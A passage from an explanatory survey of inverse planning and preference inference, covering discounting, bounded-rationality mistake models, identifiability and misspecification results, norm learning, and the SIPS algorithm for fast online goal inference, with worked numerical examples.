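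The textbook makes this comparison with a procrastinator. Someone has a task with a deadline about ten days away. Doing the work lowers their utility by 1, each day of waiting lowers it by 0.1, and the reward for finishing is unknown. The person waits day after day. Two versions of the program infer the person's preferences from this behavior, and they differ only in that one fixes k at zero, which means no discounting, while the other allows several values. With two days left, the version without discounting has almost ruled out that the person cares about the task, and it gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do it at the last minute. The version that allows discounting gives about 0.2. If the person then does the work on the last day, the estimates in the version without discounting change drastically, to a large reward and an extremely erratic person who missed a good option nine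 times out of ten. In the other version, the estimate of the reward rises and the estimate of the noise hardly changes.

The textbook also models the bias of short-sighted planning, using a parameter that limits how many steps ahead the agent looks. Suppose someone always chooses a prize they know, chocolate, over an unknown one that might be champagne. The more turns they have left, the more they could gain by trying the unknown prize once. If they have many turns left and still don't try it, an observer who assumes perfect planning must conclude that they love chocolate. If the observer allows for short-sightedness, the same behaviour may only mean that the person didn't think far enough ahead to see the benefit of trying the unknown prize.

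These parameters also involve a value judgment, because the program treats the undiscounted utilities as what the person really wants and k as a distortion. Someone who thinks immediate pleasure should count for more can find and change this assumption in the code, which a model with only α would not allow.

But a parameter's label can be wrong even when it is clear. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether people value delayed money hyperbolically because it is hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. The pattern was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent, grew when the researchers made the problems more complex, and appeared almost unchanged in similar calculations that involved no delay. If the discount parameter k partly measures confusion, an assistant that reads it as temptation may hide the donuts from someone who only needed simpler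 information. The experiments were about money, so they don't show that cigarette cravings work the same way.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Discounting changes how a person values outcomes. People also make mistakes, such as locking themselves out of the house, while pursuing a goal they are clear about. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) wrote a program with a separate subroutine for each of three kinds of mistake.

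- At each step there is a small chance that the agent confuses its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to spell. The agent may later correct itself.
- The agent plans only part of the way, within a limited search budget, carries out that partial plan and then plans again.
- There is a small chance that the agent does something other than the action it planned, for example by dropping a block.

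The researchers tested the program on two puzzles. One was a gem maze like that of Ying and colleagues, with three gems and single-use keys. In one clear example, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then has no way to get another for the second. Onlookers realised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the gem was now out of reach. The standard softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. That model assumes an agent who has worked out the whole maze and makes mistakes only in individual moves, so it can't represent someone who failed to think ahead.

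In the other puzzle, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", onlookers took this for a misspelling of "pear". The softmax model assigned a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full program's judgments correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem puzzle (18 people) and 0.86 in the word puzzle (27 people), across 16 sequences in each. Alanqary and colleagues also removed each subroutine in turn. Without limited planning, the program did much worse on maze sequences with planning mistakes, and without action errors it did much worse on sequences with stray moves. In the word puzzle, the versions without goal confusion did worse on misspellings.

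Models that allowed only action errors did slightly better than the full program on stray moves in the maze, and some simpler models slightly outperformed it on planning and action mistakes in the word puzzle. The researchers suspect that the planning mistakes in the puzzle were too brief for the full program to help, since the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which random noise can explain. Softmax may be good enough when mistakes are quickly corrected. The full program is most useful for mistakes that last, where an observer who misreads the agent will also be wrong for longer.

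The separate subroutines let an inspector see the program's diagnosis of what kind of mistake a person made, as well as the goal it inferred. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the door probably made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for them. An assistant should respond differently to each. The experiments compared the program's inferences with people's only for goals, so they don't show that its diagnoses are right. When the researchers asked some participants about the mistakes, most noticed that something had gone wrong, but in the word puzzle they correctly identified action mistakes only 20 percent of the time. People can apparently infer the goal without knowing what kind of mistake they saw, so their judgments would be a poor standard for testing the diagnoses.

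### Errors of attention

A driver who skids on ice may have wanted to take the risk or may not have noticed the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who pays attention to only some of the objects on the road and plans perfectly as though the others weren't there. The driver tends to notice objects that matter for the plan, since ignoring them leads to bad results, but paying attention to each additional object takes mental effort. Each type of object, such as ice, traffic cones or parked cars, also has a weight that makes the driver more or less likely to notice it. On a small grid with two icy patches, a driver with no bias avoids both, one with a weight of −10 for ice drives over the first, and one with a weight of −100 drives over both.

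Banerjee and colleagues used this model to check whether a more flexible noise model could replace it. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tends to overlook ice and fitted to them a standard model that assumes full attention. The fit could adjust α, add purely random moves, change the discount rate and even assume that the driver enjoys ice. The fitted driver was still noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mainly used the first of two icy gaps between the cones, whereas the original used both about equally. So in some cases no setting of noise and tastes, at least within that family of models, reproduces the effects of inattention.

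They then tried to recover the weights of simulated drivers. On the grid, with 1,000 drivers, the method worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers notice one whatever their bias, so little can be inferred about the weight from their behaviour. In traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the method recovered three other attention weights for 215 simulated drivers, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. The researchers gave the model the drivers' true rewards and used no human drivers, so these tests show that the method can find a bias when its account of the mind is correct, but not that the account fits people.

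*More than Irrational* (2025) does something similar for memory. The limit on what a person remembers is an explicit parameter, and the observer estimates both this limit and the resulting distorted beliefs while the person acts. For all of these models, someone must first write down the possible biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated whether a computer could learn them from data instead.

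### People who are still learning what they like

Most of the errors so far are stable. Fred's k, for example, is the same every morning. But someone who has just joined a film service may watch a documentary, a comedy and a few thrillers before finding out that they like thrillers best. Until then, their choices are poor evidence of their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film. It proves theorems about idealised learners and does not measure real ones.

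The answer depends on what the observer assumes about how the person learns. The observer might assume that the person has *no regret*. Regret is the total enjoyment the person missed by not choosing the best option from the start, and "no regret" means that the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the person's favourite by assuming it is whatever they chose last. The observer's loss at each step equals the person's loss one step earlier. If enjoyment of the best and worst options differs by at most 1, the observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 more than the person's regret.

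The observer cannot reliably learn anything beyond the favourite. In the proof, a viewer watches only thrillers from the first day. This viewer may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may enjoy all films equally. Either way, the viewer has zero regret and leaves the same record, so any estimate of the viewer's tastes must be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases, however long the observer watches.

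The other assumption is that the person chooses by softmax, using an estimate of their own tastes that grows more accurate over time. The observer can then recover the strength of every preference from how often the person chooses each option. Suppose someone watches 100 films, of which 60 are thrillers, 30 are comedies and 10 are documentaries. With α = 1, the utility of thrillers is ln(60/30) = 0.69 higher than that of comedies, which is ln(30/10) = 1.10 higher than that of documentaries. The person's early experiments distort these figures, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error per step shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough.

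The softmax learner reveals more because they keep making mistakes, and make small mistakes more often than large ones. Someone who always picks a thriller gives the observer no way to compare comedies with documentaries. The guarantee holds only if the person tries every option at least once, and the bound becomes weak if they choose some options very rarely. The observer must also know α, because if its true value were 2 rather than 1, both gaps in the example would be half as large.

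Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that perfect softmax choice is unrealistic, because it requires exact knowledge of each option's value. They leave biased learners to future work, so the theorems don't cover a viewer who is both exploring and giving in to temptation. An inspector can still use the theorems to check whether a system concludes more than its assumptions allow. Suppose a film service assumes only that its viewers have no regret, and reports that one of them likes comedies more than documentaries. The viewing record alone can't guarantee that ranking, so the inspector should look for its source in the prior.

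## What choices cannot reveal about values

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. For example, someone's taste for comedies is not identifiable from their viewing record if they watch only thrillers.

Values are harder to infer from choices when the observer is also unsure how the person makes decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) trace behaviour to two hidden causes, a reward and a *planner*. The planner takes any reward and returns a complete way of behaving, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. In the café program, the planner is the softmax rule with α = 1, and H1 and H2 are the candidate rewards. The observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of planner and reward could produce.

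### The café with other planners

The café program gave a posterior probability of 0.94 to the hypothesis that the walker prefers the café. The same walk gives a different posterior if α is changed.

| Assumed α | Chance of choosing the café under H1 | Chance under H2 | Posterior for H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

At α = 0.1 the walker chooses almost at random, so a visit to the café is weak evidence about their tastes. At α = −1 the walker tends to pick whatever they like less, so a donut lover nearly always walks on to the café, and the visit counts against H1. An observer who gave the three values of α equal priors would conclude that −1 is the most probable value, at 0.41, because a donut lover with α = −1 is more likely than anyone else in the table to walk past the nearer shop.

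More visits would separate these cases, since each combination of α and tastes predicts a different share of visits to the café. But no number of visits can rule out a person who gets −3 from the café and −1 from the donut shop, gains 1 from each step, and has an α of −1. Including the walk, the café is worth −3 + 2 = −1 to this person and the donut shop −1 + 1 = 0. The softmax weights are exp(−1 × −1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, so they choose the café with probability 0.73, the same as someone with the tastes in H1 and an α of 1.

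The utility of walking has to change sign along with the tastes. If each step still lowered this person's utility by 1, the café would have a utility of −5 and the donut shop −2. They would choose the café 95 percent of the time, and a long record of their choices would reveal the reversed tastes. Once every sign is reversed, α × U is unchanged for every option in every situation.

Suppose the observer takes H1 and H2 with α = 1, adds the mirror image of each, and gives all four equal priors. After the walk, H1 and its mirror image each have probability 0.47, and H2 and its mirror image each have 0.03. The probability that the person prefers the café is then 0.50, the same as before the walk, and it would still be 0.50 after a thousand visits.

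### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't break the tie between these explanations by choosing the simpler one, as scientists often do. This is so even though saying that a person likes the café sounds simpler than saying that they hate it and act against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

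If a planner and a reward together fit a person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. A program that writes out the pair therefore needs only about one more line to write out the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because each needs only a few more lines than a description of the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards and does what the person does. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, so the person never makes a mistake. A third changes the 1 to −1 and has the planner take the smallest immediate reward, so the person fails at every step.

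A sensible pair has to contain more because it must also separate mistakes from real choices and specify how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these buyers has to include how much of each price was error, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. People's judgments about what is rational don't settle this either, because they vary between cultures and may change when someone hears an argument. The sensible pair is therefore longer than the absurd ones, so a prior that favours short programs will favour the absurd ones.

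Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are longer, citing examples like these and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible pair is written as a single character. The sensible pair's opposite is harder to rule out, because even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, adding two minus signs would produce the opposite at almost the same length.

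People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they cannot have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue it. In the café program, the line that sets α to a positive number is one such assumption.

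### How far a slightly wrong model moves the answer

An observer who rules out perverse planners will still have a model of the person that is wrong in smaller ways. Researchers call this *misspecification* and disagree about how much damage a small amount of it does.

Some errors in the inferred reward are harmless. Suppose the walker gained 5 on reaching a street corner and lost 5 on leaving it. Everyone who reaches the corner also leaves it, so nobody's choices would change. The general form of this adjustment attaches a number Φ, called a potential, to each state:

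new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward tomorrow. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a potential of this kind. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that such adjustments do not change the ranking of all possible ways of behaving. An assistant that pursued the adjusted reward would therefore still act well.

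But γ appears in the formula, so an adjustment that is harmless at one discount factor may not be at another. Suppose a person with a γ of 0.90 is indifferent between going out and staying in, and an observer assumes a γ of 0.91. The observer can't rule out that going out brings a reward of 910 tonight and a loss of 1,000 tomorrow, because the total is zero at 0.91. At the person's real discount factor, that evening would be worth 10. If the amounts were a hundred times larger, the error would be 1,000, and the person's behaviour doesn't limit how large the amounts can be.

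Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that slightly wrong assumptions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ or about how actions change the world, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. These proofs cover agents who discount by a constant proportion, and Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting as an open question.

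A wrong α does much less harm, provided it has the right sign. Softmax choices depend only on α multiplied by utility, so, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a person with an unexpected α looks exactly like a person with the expected α and larger or smaller utilities. In the table, α = 0.1 almost erased the inference because the table covers a single visit and two hypotheses with fixed utilities. Given a long record and utilities that can vary, an observer who wrongly assumed 0.1 would see 73 percent of walks end at the café and infer that its net advantage is 10 instead of 1, but would still get the order of preference right.

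However, comparisons with anything the observer fixed in advance would be wrong. If the program holds the cost of a step at 1, this observer will conclude that the walker would go 11 extra steps for the café, when the walker would actually go 2.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that when actions are continuous, for any recorded data and any margin of error, there could be a person who stays within that margin of the observer's model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. But this person is contrived, because they depart from the model only at the exact actions in the record.

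Hong and colleagues then add an assumption, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that choices respond steadily to reward. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the error.

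They tested this on simulated agents with known biases and on data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true human. The observer started with a model of a near-perfect player and had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. As the researchers blended more of the human behaviour into the observer's model, the error in the inferred position shrank, and small errors in the model never produced terrible inferences. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers knew in which direction the truth lay, which someone improving a model of a real person doesn't know.

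Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure because utilities of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but imply opposite preferences. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. Their own measure has the opposite weakness to squared error, since it ignores how much is at stake. It assigns the maximum distance between someone who barely prefers the café and someone who barely prefers donuts, although mistaking one for the other would do little harm.

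Much of the disagreement comes from which rewards each side allows. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including 910 tonight and −1,000 tomorrow. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, only one number can vary, so huge positive and negative rewards that cancel out are impossible. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Most of the programs described so far work with a short list of goals, such as three food trucks or four gems, which partly protects them against small errors in the planner.

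Skalse and Abate also showed that a softmax observer can tolerate a person's errors exactly when the person behaves as a softmax chooser with a slightly different reward would. The 2026 work on active inverse reinforcement learning adopts an assumption of this kind, which covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. It proves that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This guarantee does not cover Fred the smoker, because the reward that would explain his smoking is far from what he wants.

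An inferred reward can also fit the data closely and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person is assumed to seek reward noisily, then for any behaviour in which every option has some probability of being chosen, there is a reward that explains it perfectly. The method therefore returns a definite reward even when the assumption is false, and that reward may not be the person's own.

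### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it by hand, using a neural network whose structure imitates planning. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the planner from the reward, so they tried two versions, each with an extra assumption. The first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards. The second started with a nearly rational planner, then adjusted both the planner and the reward to fit the behaviour.

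Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it. Hong and colleagues conclude that learning people's biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes leaving out the planner and training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the rewards are known. This avoids having to choose a model of human error, but it also means the program contains no explicit model of error to inspect.

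Other researchers have used known rewards more modestly, to estimate a person's α or their beliefs about how the world works. One team estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. This assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though few people would dispute it.

### Priors, questions and caution

Observation can't supply the missing assumptions, so defenders of preference inference have looked for good ones elsewhere. A popular source is *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest building this idea into the prior by making a planner's probability depend on how much computation it needs. They think this may avoid the identifiability problem. Someone who works out the best option and then takes the worst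 has wasted effort, so such a prior can treat that person as unlikely.

Low computation can't be the only criterion, because a planner that ignores rewards and acts from habit needs less computation than any sensible one. The prior also has to assume that people's thinking serves their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, but they thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly adopt a charitable standard instead of relying on evolution, and try to make sense of people as rational while allowing for mistakes. In a probabilistic program, this assumption can be as simple as a prior that excludes negative values of α.

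Different kinds of evidence help with different ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that watching someone in sufficiently varied environments guarantees that the inferred reward transfers to new ones, even if the observer can't determine the reward completely. But this doesn't help an observer identify the mirror-image walker, who behaves normally in every environment.

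Asking people what they prefer can help. The four hypotheses about the walker left the probability of preferring the café at 0.50. If the walker says "I prefer the café", and the observer assumes that people answer such questions truthfully nine times in ten, the probability rises to 0.90. If the observer allows that a perverse walker also gives perverse answers, it stays at 0.50. An answer is another piece of behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption about the speaker to learn from it. Honesty is an easier assumption to defend than perfect planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their values.

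An assistant can also act cautiously when its posterior is wide. Suppose it has to bring the walker lunch, which is worth 3 if it is the walker's favourite and 1 if it isn't. If the café has a 0.94 probability of being the favourite, bringing café food is worth 2.88 on average, so asking first is worthwhile only if the interruption reduces the value by less than 0.12. If the probability is 0.55, the average is 2.10, and the assistant should ask if the interruption reduces the value by less than 0.90.

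Caution of this kind works only if the assistant's posterior is wide when it should be. The observer who treated Fred's lapses as random noise was almost certain that he preferred smoking, and an assistant with that posterior would have no reason to ask him. The assistant has to be uncertain about the planner as well as the reward to be cautious in the right cases. But caution doesn't help if the assistant allows every possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it will do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

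### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

These replies all assume that a person has utilities for an observer to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption for much of human life. They object to the view that human values amount to preferences, that a utility function can represent those preferences, and that an AI system should try to satisfy them. They do not oppose inverse planning itself, and Tan Zhi-Xuan helped build the gem-maze models described earlier.

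They argue that utilities leave out much of what people care about. A reward that depends only on the present state can't express the wish to keep a promise, unless the state includes a record of the promise. Utilities over whole histories can express it, but they make it even harder to identify a person's utility function from their choices. For example, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits perfectly.

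A utility function also ranks every pair of options, including pairs that people sometimes can't rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If people facing this choice split evenly, a softmax observer model will infer that the options are about equally good. But in that case a small bonus for moving should be enough to decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't be.

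Their deeper objection is that preferences come from reasons and values. The café program assigns the café a utility of 3 without any reason. The walker may care about animals, their own health or the friend who works there, and these reasons lead to different choices once the café starts to serve meat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a person who evaluates the options by several standards, then weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then chooses. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for standards such as "helpful", within a more structured model of the person.

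Preferences also change as people learn, adapt to hardship or fall into addiction, and an assistant that aims to satisfy them may end up shaping them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want an AI system to follow standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, by admitting uncertainty about what the person wants, leaving hard choices to them and refusing to harm others on their behalf.

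The people affected would negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people with different values can agree on rules for a particular kind of system more easily than on a single ranking of every outcome. When people can't agree, they can use separate systems if this would do little harm to others. Separate systems are dangerous when one party's system harms another's interests. In those cases, the authors can only hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

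### Inferring shared norms from behaviour

An AI system must know what norms are in force to respect them, and people rarely write them all down. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) infer norms much as inverse planning infers goals. They add norms to a *Markov game*, which is a Markov decision process with several agents. A norm is a rule that classifies an agent's behaviour so far as compliance or violation. Each agent has beliefs about which norms the others share, and incurs a penalty for breaking a norm it believes in.

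The agents live in a simulated world of apple trees, private territories and a river. Apples grow more slowly when the river is polluted. A prohibition might forbid taking apples from someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 percent polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

A newcomer learns a group's norms by watching its members act in ways that self-interest doesn't explain. Suppose, for illustration, that eating an apple on a neighbour's land is worth 2 to an agent if no norm forbids it and −2 if one does, while walking past is worth 0. With α = 1, the agent walks past with probability 0.12 if there is no norm and 0.88 if there is one. A newcomer who initially gives the norm a probability of 0.05 will raise it to 0.28 after seeing one agent walk past, 0.74 after two and 0.96 after three. The newcomer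 can combine evidence from the whole group because it assumes that everyone shares the same norms.

In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms while a newcomer watched and considered 68 candidate norms. After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83 percent of the real norms on average. Earlier methods that learn from punishment without an explicit model needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms the newcomer believed in were real. A quarter of the way through, it had learned 25 percent of the real norms, and 47 percent of the norms it believed in were real. More observation therefore taught it more of the real norms but also increased the share of its beliefs that were false.

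The errors are again identifiability problems. The newcomer came to believe in a rule against moving while the river was more than 55 percent dirty. Nobody ever broke this rule, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The newcomer also accepted overlapping rules, such as duties to clean at 30 and at 40 percent, because the program updated each candidate separately, so one rule couldn't explain away the evidence for another. And the newcomer gave a probability of only 0.4 to a real norm that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, so they often failed, and the newcomer took their failures as evidence against the duty.

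Groups that followed the five norms collected more apples in total and kept their fields alive. Prohibitions survived as new agents replaced old ones, even with lifespans of 50 steps, but obligations were lost even with lifespans of 600. Three agents that started without established norms converged on a shared set, but many of those norms served no purpose. All the agents were simulated, and the researchers designed them to want to comply. The newcomer also knew from the start that everyone liked apples. With real people, it would have to work out whether someone who leaves an apple is obeying a rule or isn't hungry, which is another version of the planner and reward problem.

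Defenders of preference-based inference can reply that norms don't remove the need for it, because a good assistant still has to find out what a person wants for lunch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree. They recommend structured models of human decisions for this purpose, and they accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They also describe preferences as evidence about values. People negotiating norms need that evidence too, because they have to know what each party stands to lose.

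Defenders can also answer part of the complaint about utilities, because a probabilistic program doesn't have to give each outcome a single number. Its hypotheses can be logical goals that cover a stretch of time, or separate scores for separate values with no fixed exchange rate between them. But adding either kind gives the observer more hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, so a richer account of values needs stronger priors or more evidence.

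Probabilistic programs are less useful when preferences change. A program could correctly infer that someone wanted a demanding career at 25 and a quiet life at 40. An assistant helping the 25-year-old plan would still need some other basis for deciding how much the 40-year-old's wishes should count.

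## Making inference fast enough to follow a person in real time

A richer account of what people value adds more hypotheses, and each one takes time to check. An assistant helping someone cook may have only a second or two between actions. Most of the programs described so far would be too slow, because scoring a single step requires Q(s, a), the value of that step including everything that follows it.

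The usual way to compute Q is *value iteration*. The computer starts with a rough value for every state the agent could be in, recalculates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The observer has to do this separately for every goal before seeing the first action.

This is easy for a street with two restaurants. A gem maze has about 100,000 states, because each combination of position, keys and open doors is a separate state. A puzzle about attacks on ten computer servers has about 10^30 states. A machine that updated a trillion states per second would take about 30 billion years to update each one once. Nearly all of that work would be wasted, since the person being watched passes through only a small fraction of the states.

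Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), avoid most of this work with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS doesn't have to work everything out in advance because the people it models don't. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, explained in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that an observer needn't think further ahead than the person being observed.

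### An agent that plans a little at a time

SIPS assumes that the agent makes a partial plan, carries it out and then plans again. At each step the agent runs this program:

```
if the plan has run out, or something unexpected happened:
    budget = draw from a negative binomial (r, q)
    plan   = plan + search(current state, goal, budget)
take the next action in the plan
```

The budget is the number of states the agent examines before it stops searching. After each state, the agent is inclined to continue with probability q and to give up otherwise, and it stops the r-th time it is inclined to give up. Most of the tests used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. This rule makes very short and very long searches unlikely.

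The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. A* scores each state by adding the distance travelled to reach it to an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next, whereas the SIPS agent picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−score/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise. If two states have scores of 10 and 11, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to pick the better one when γ is 0.1, but only about 7 times as likely when γ is 0.5. When the search budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it picked.

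Only the planning is random. The agent follows its plan exactly, so its mistakes come from stopping the search too soon. Alanqary and colleagues later used this kind of limited planning in their program for modeling human mistakes.

### What the observer does at each step

The observer uses *sequential Monte Carlo*, keeping a weighted set of hypotheses and updating them with each observation. In SIPS, a hypothesis is a goal together with a partial plan for reaching it. MIT CSAIL illustrates the idea with a friend who is cooking. You might guess that your friend will preheat the oven and make dough for an apple pie. If your friend does make dough, you drop the dishes that don't need any and think a few steps further ahead about the rest.

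The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a set of goals from the prior and give them equal weights.
2. When the person acts, check whether each hypothesis already has a plan that covers this step. If it does, no planning is necessary. If it doesn't, run the agent program above to extend the plan.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis. The model assumes that observations are slightly noisy, so a plan that is a little off loses weight without dropping to zero.
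4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, *resample*. The observer draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the good hypotheses and removes most of the bad ones.
5. After resampling, *rejuvenate* the set by proposing changes to it. One kind of change brings in a goal that is close to the person's present state, even if the observer discarded that goal earlier. Another goes back to roughly where a hypothesised path parted from the real one and replans from there. A standard acceptance test decides which changes to keep, so that the proposals don't distort the posterior.

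The *effective sample size* determines when to resample. When the weights add up to 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. Ten hypotheses with equal weights have an effective size of 10. If one has a weight of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, the effective size is only 1.2, and nine tenths of the computing goes into hypotheses that barely matter.

Step 2 saves the most time. Most hypotheses already have a plan for the next action, so the observer calls the planner for only a few of them.

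### Speed and accuracy in 2020

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which runs value iteration for every goal and then applies the softmax rule. Full value iteration often failed to converge even after a million iterations, so they used two versions that needed less computation. The standard version updated randomly chosen states, up to 250,000 times. The privileged version received the agent's whole path in advance and concentrated its updates on the states along it. This makes it unusable for following a person in real time, but it shows how well the method performs when it updates the most relevant states.

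The table gives each method's average seconds per step, followed by how often it ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the path was visible.

| Problem | Goals | States | SIPS | Standard baseline | Privileged baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.55 s, 0.67 | 0.16 s, 0.92 | 0.12 s, 0.86 |
| Gem maze | 3 | about 10^5 | 0.86 s, 0.74 | 154 s, 0.33 | 7.01 s, 0.80 |
| Block words | 5 | about 10^5 | 4.15 s, 0.91 | 63.6 s, 0.56 | 2.12 s, 0.96 |
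| Server attacks | 20 | about 10^30 | 28.0 s, 0.87 | 1,069 s, 0.05 | 6.00 s, 1.00 |

In the gem maze, SIPS was about 180 times faster than the standard baseline. The baseline did no better than guessing because its values hadn't converged, so a working version would have taken even longer. The taxi problem has only 125 states, few enough that solving everything in advance works well, and there the baseline was both faster and more accurate than SIPS.

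SIPS compares less well with the privileged baseline, which was more accurate at this point in all four problems. With 20 goals, the privileged baseline was also faster and ranked the true goal first more often at every point measured. It scored 0.94, 1.00 and 1.00 with a quarter, half and three quarters of the path visible, while SIPS scored 0.65, 0.87 and 0.87. SIPS was better at giving the true goal a high probability, which averaged 0.87 at three quarters of the path, compared with 0.53 for the privileged baseline.

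Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues attribute this to their model of the agent. If people stick to their plans, a few steps are strong evidence of which plan they chose. But SIPS was right 87 percent of the time, and the average probability it gave the true goal was also 87 percent. For these to match, that probability must have been close to 1 in most of the cases SIPS got right and close to 0 in most of the cases it got wrong. An assistant relying on SIPS would have had little warning of those errors.

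The averages also don't show how much of the time is spent before the first step. In the gem maze, the standard baseline took 55 minutes to prepare and then 0.12 seconds per step, while SIPS took 3.3 seconds to prepare and 0.70 seconds per step. The privileged baseline took 150 seconds to prepare, so its total time would have caught up with that of SIPS after about 250 steps in an unchanged maze. With 20 goals, SIPS needed more than six minutes to prepare and then 6.6 seconds per step. In 2020, SIPS was therefore close to real time in the maze but far from it in the largest problem.

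### Tests with people

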